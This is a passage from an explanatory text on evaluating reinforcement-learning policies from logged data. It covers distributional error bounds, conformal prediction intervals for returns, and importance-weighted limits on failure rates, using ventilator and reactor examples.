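$$N^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

where N is the number of transitions, d is the number of inputs and β measures smoothness. This can be very slow. With 36 inputs, as many as DeepVent's patient variables, and β = 2, halving the error could take a million times as much data.

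The error in this result is the average gap between the true and estimated quantiles over all levels. If that average is 1 but the whole gap lies in the worst tenth, CVaR at α = 0.1 can be wrong by 10. A guarantee for the whole distribution is therefore much weaker for its tail. Kuang and colleagues report that the method estimated the mean more accurately than standard methods in their experiments, but this doesn't show how well it estimates rare failures.

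### Intervals for a single future return

A doctor may want to know the range of outcomes to expect for the next patient. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, construct such a range with conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to decide how wide its intervals should be:

1. Train a model of the return distribution on one part of the records and keep the rest for calibration.
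2. For each calibration state, add up the next k recorded rewards and use a random draw from the model for everything after them.
3. Record the distance between this approximate return and the model's predicted mean.
4. Resample the calibration data in proportion to weights that correct for differences in states and in the k recorded actions.
5. For a 90% interval, find the distance that about 90% of the resampled cases do not exceed, and go that far on either side of the prediction for the new patient. Repeat the resampling and combine the intervals.

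Each weight uses only k action ratios, so the weights stay manageable even in long episodes. With a larger k, the method relies more on recorded rewards and less on the model, but the weights become more uneven. The guarantee is that, with enough calibration data, coverage can fall below 90% only by an amount that depends on errors in the weights and the model. The behaviour policy must give every action some minimum probability.

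Gan and colleagues tested values of k from 1 to 5 on two small simulated problems. Coverage stayed near 90%, while intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles contained too few of the returns. The method also came close to 90% on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. But the policies differed only slightly. In one problem, one transition probability changed from 0.4 to 0.5 and another from 0.8 to 0.7. The two small problems also used a discount factor of 0.8, so the first five steps carry 67% of the weight of all future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, they would carry only 5%, and the interval would depend almost entirely on the model.

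A 90% interval can also miss every failure. If the model correctly predicts controller B's mean of 91, a return of 100 is 9 away and a return of −80 is 171 away. The 90% interval is then 91 ± 9, or 82 to 100, which contains 95% of returns but none of the failures. A 96% interval would include the failures, but it would run from −80 to 262, and its upper end is far above any return the controller can achieve.

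### Failures missing from the records

If none of the recorded episodes contains a failure, the weighted estimate of the failure rate is zero, however large the weights are. A limit is still possible if the support condition holds and no episode's weight can exceed W. The new policy's failure rate is then at most W times the behaviour policy's. With no failures in n independent episodes, the 95% upper limit for the behaviour policy is about 3/n, so the limit for the new policy is about

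$$\frac{3W}{n}$$

For 1,000 episodes and a largest weight of 2, the limit is 0.6%. If each of 18 decisions can have a ratio of 2, the largest weight is 2¹⁸, or 262,144, and the limit is far above 100%, so the records can't rule out any failure rate. They may still support a useful estimate of the mean or median, and even of the worst tenth of returns if enough of the effective sample falls there.

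Even a perfect estimate of the return distribution leaves out any hazard that the reward ignores. An evaluator can estimate the chance of such a hazard by applying the same weights to the records, provided that someone measured it. Suppose batch 1 of the reactor spent 30 minutes above the temperature limit and the other three batches stayed below it. Batch 1 has a return of 10, so the problem doesn't show in the return curve. The batch's weight is 2, so the estimated chance that the new policy will exceed the limit is 2/4, or 50%, twice the rate in the records. An evaluator could use the same method to check whether the ventilator policies stay within their safety limits, which their FQE scores did not predict.
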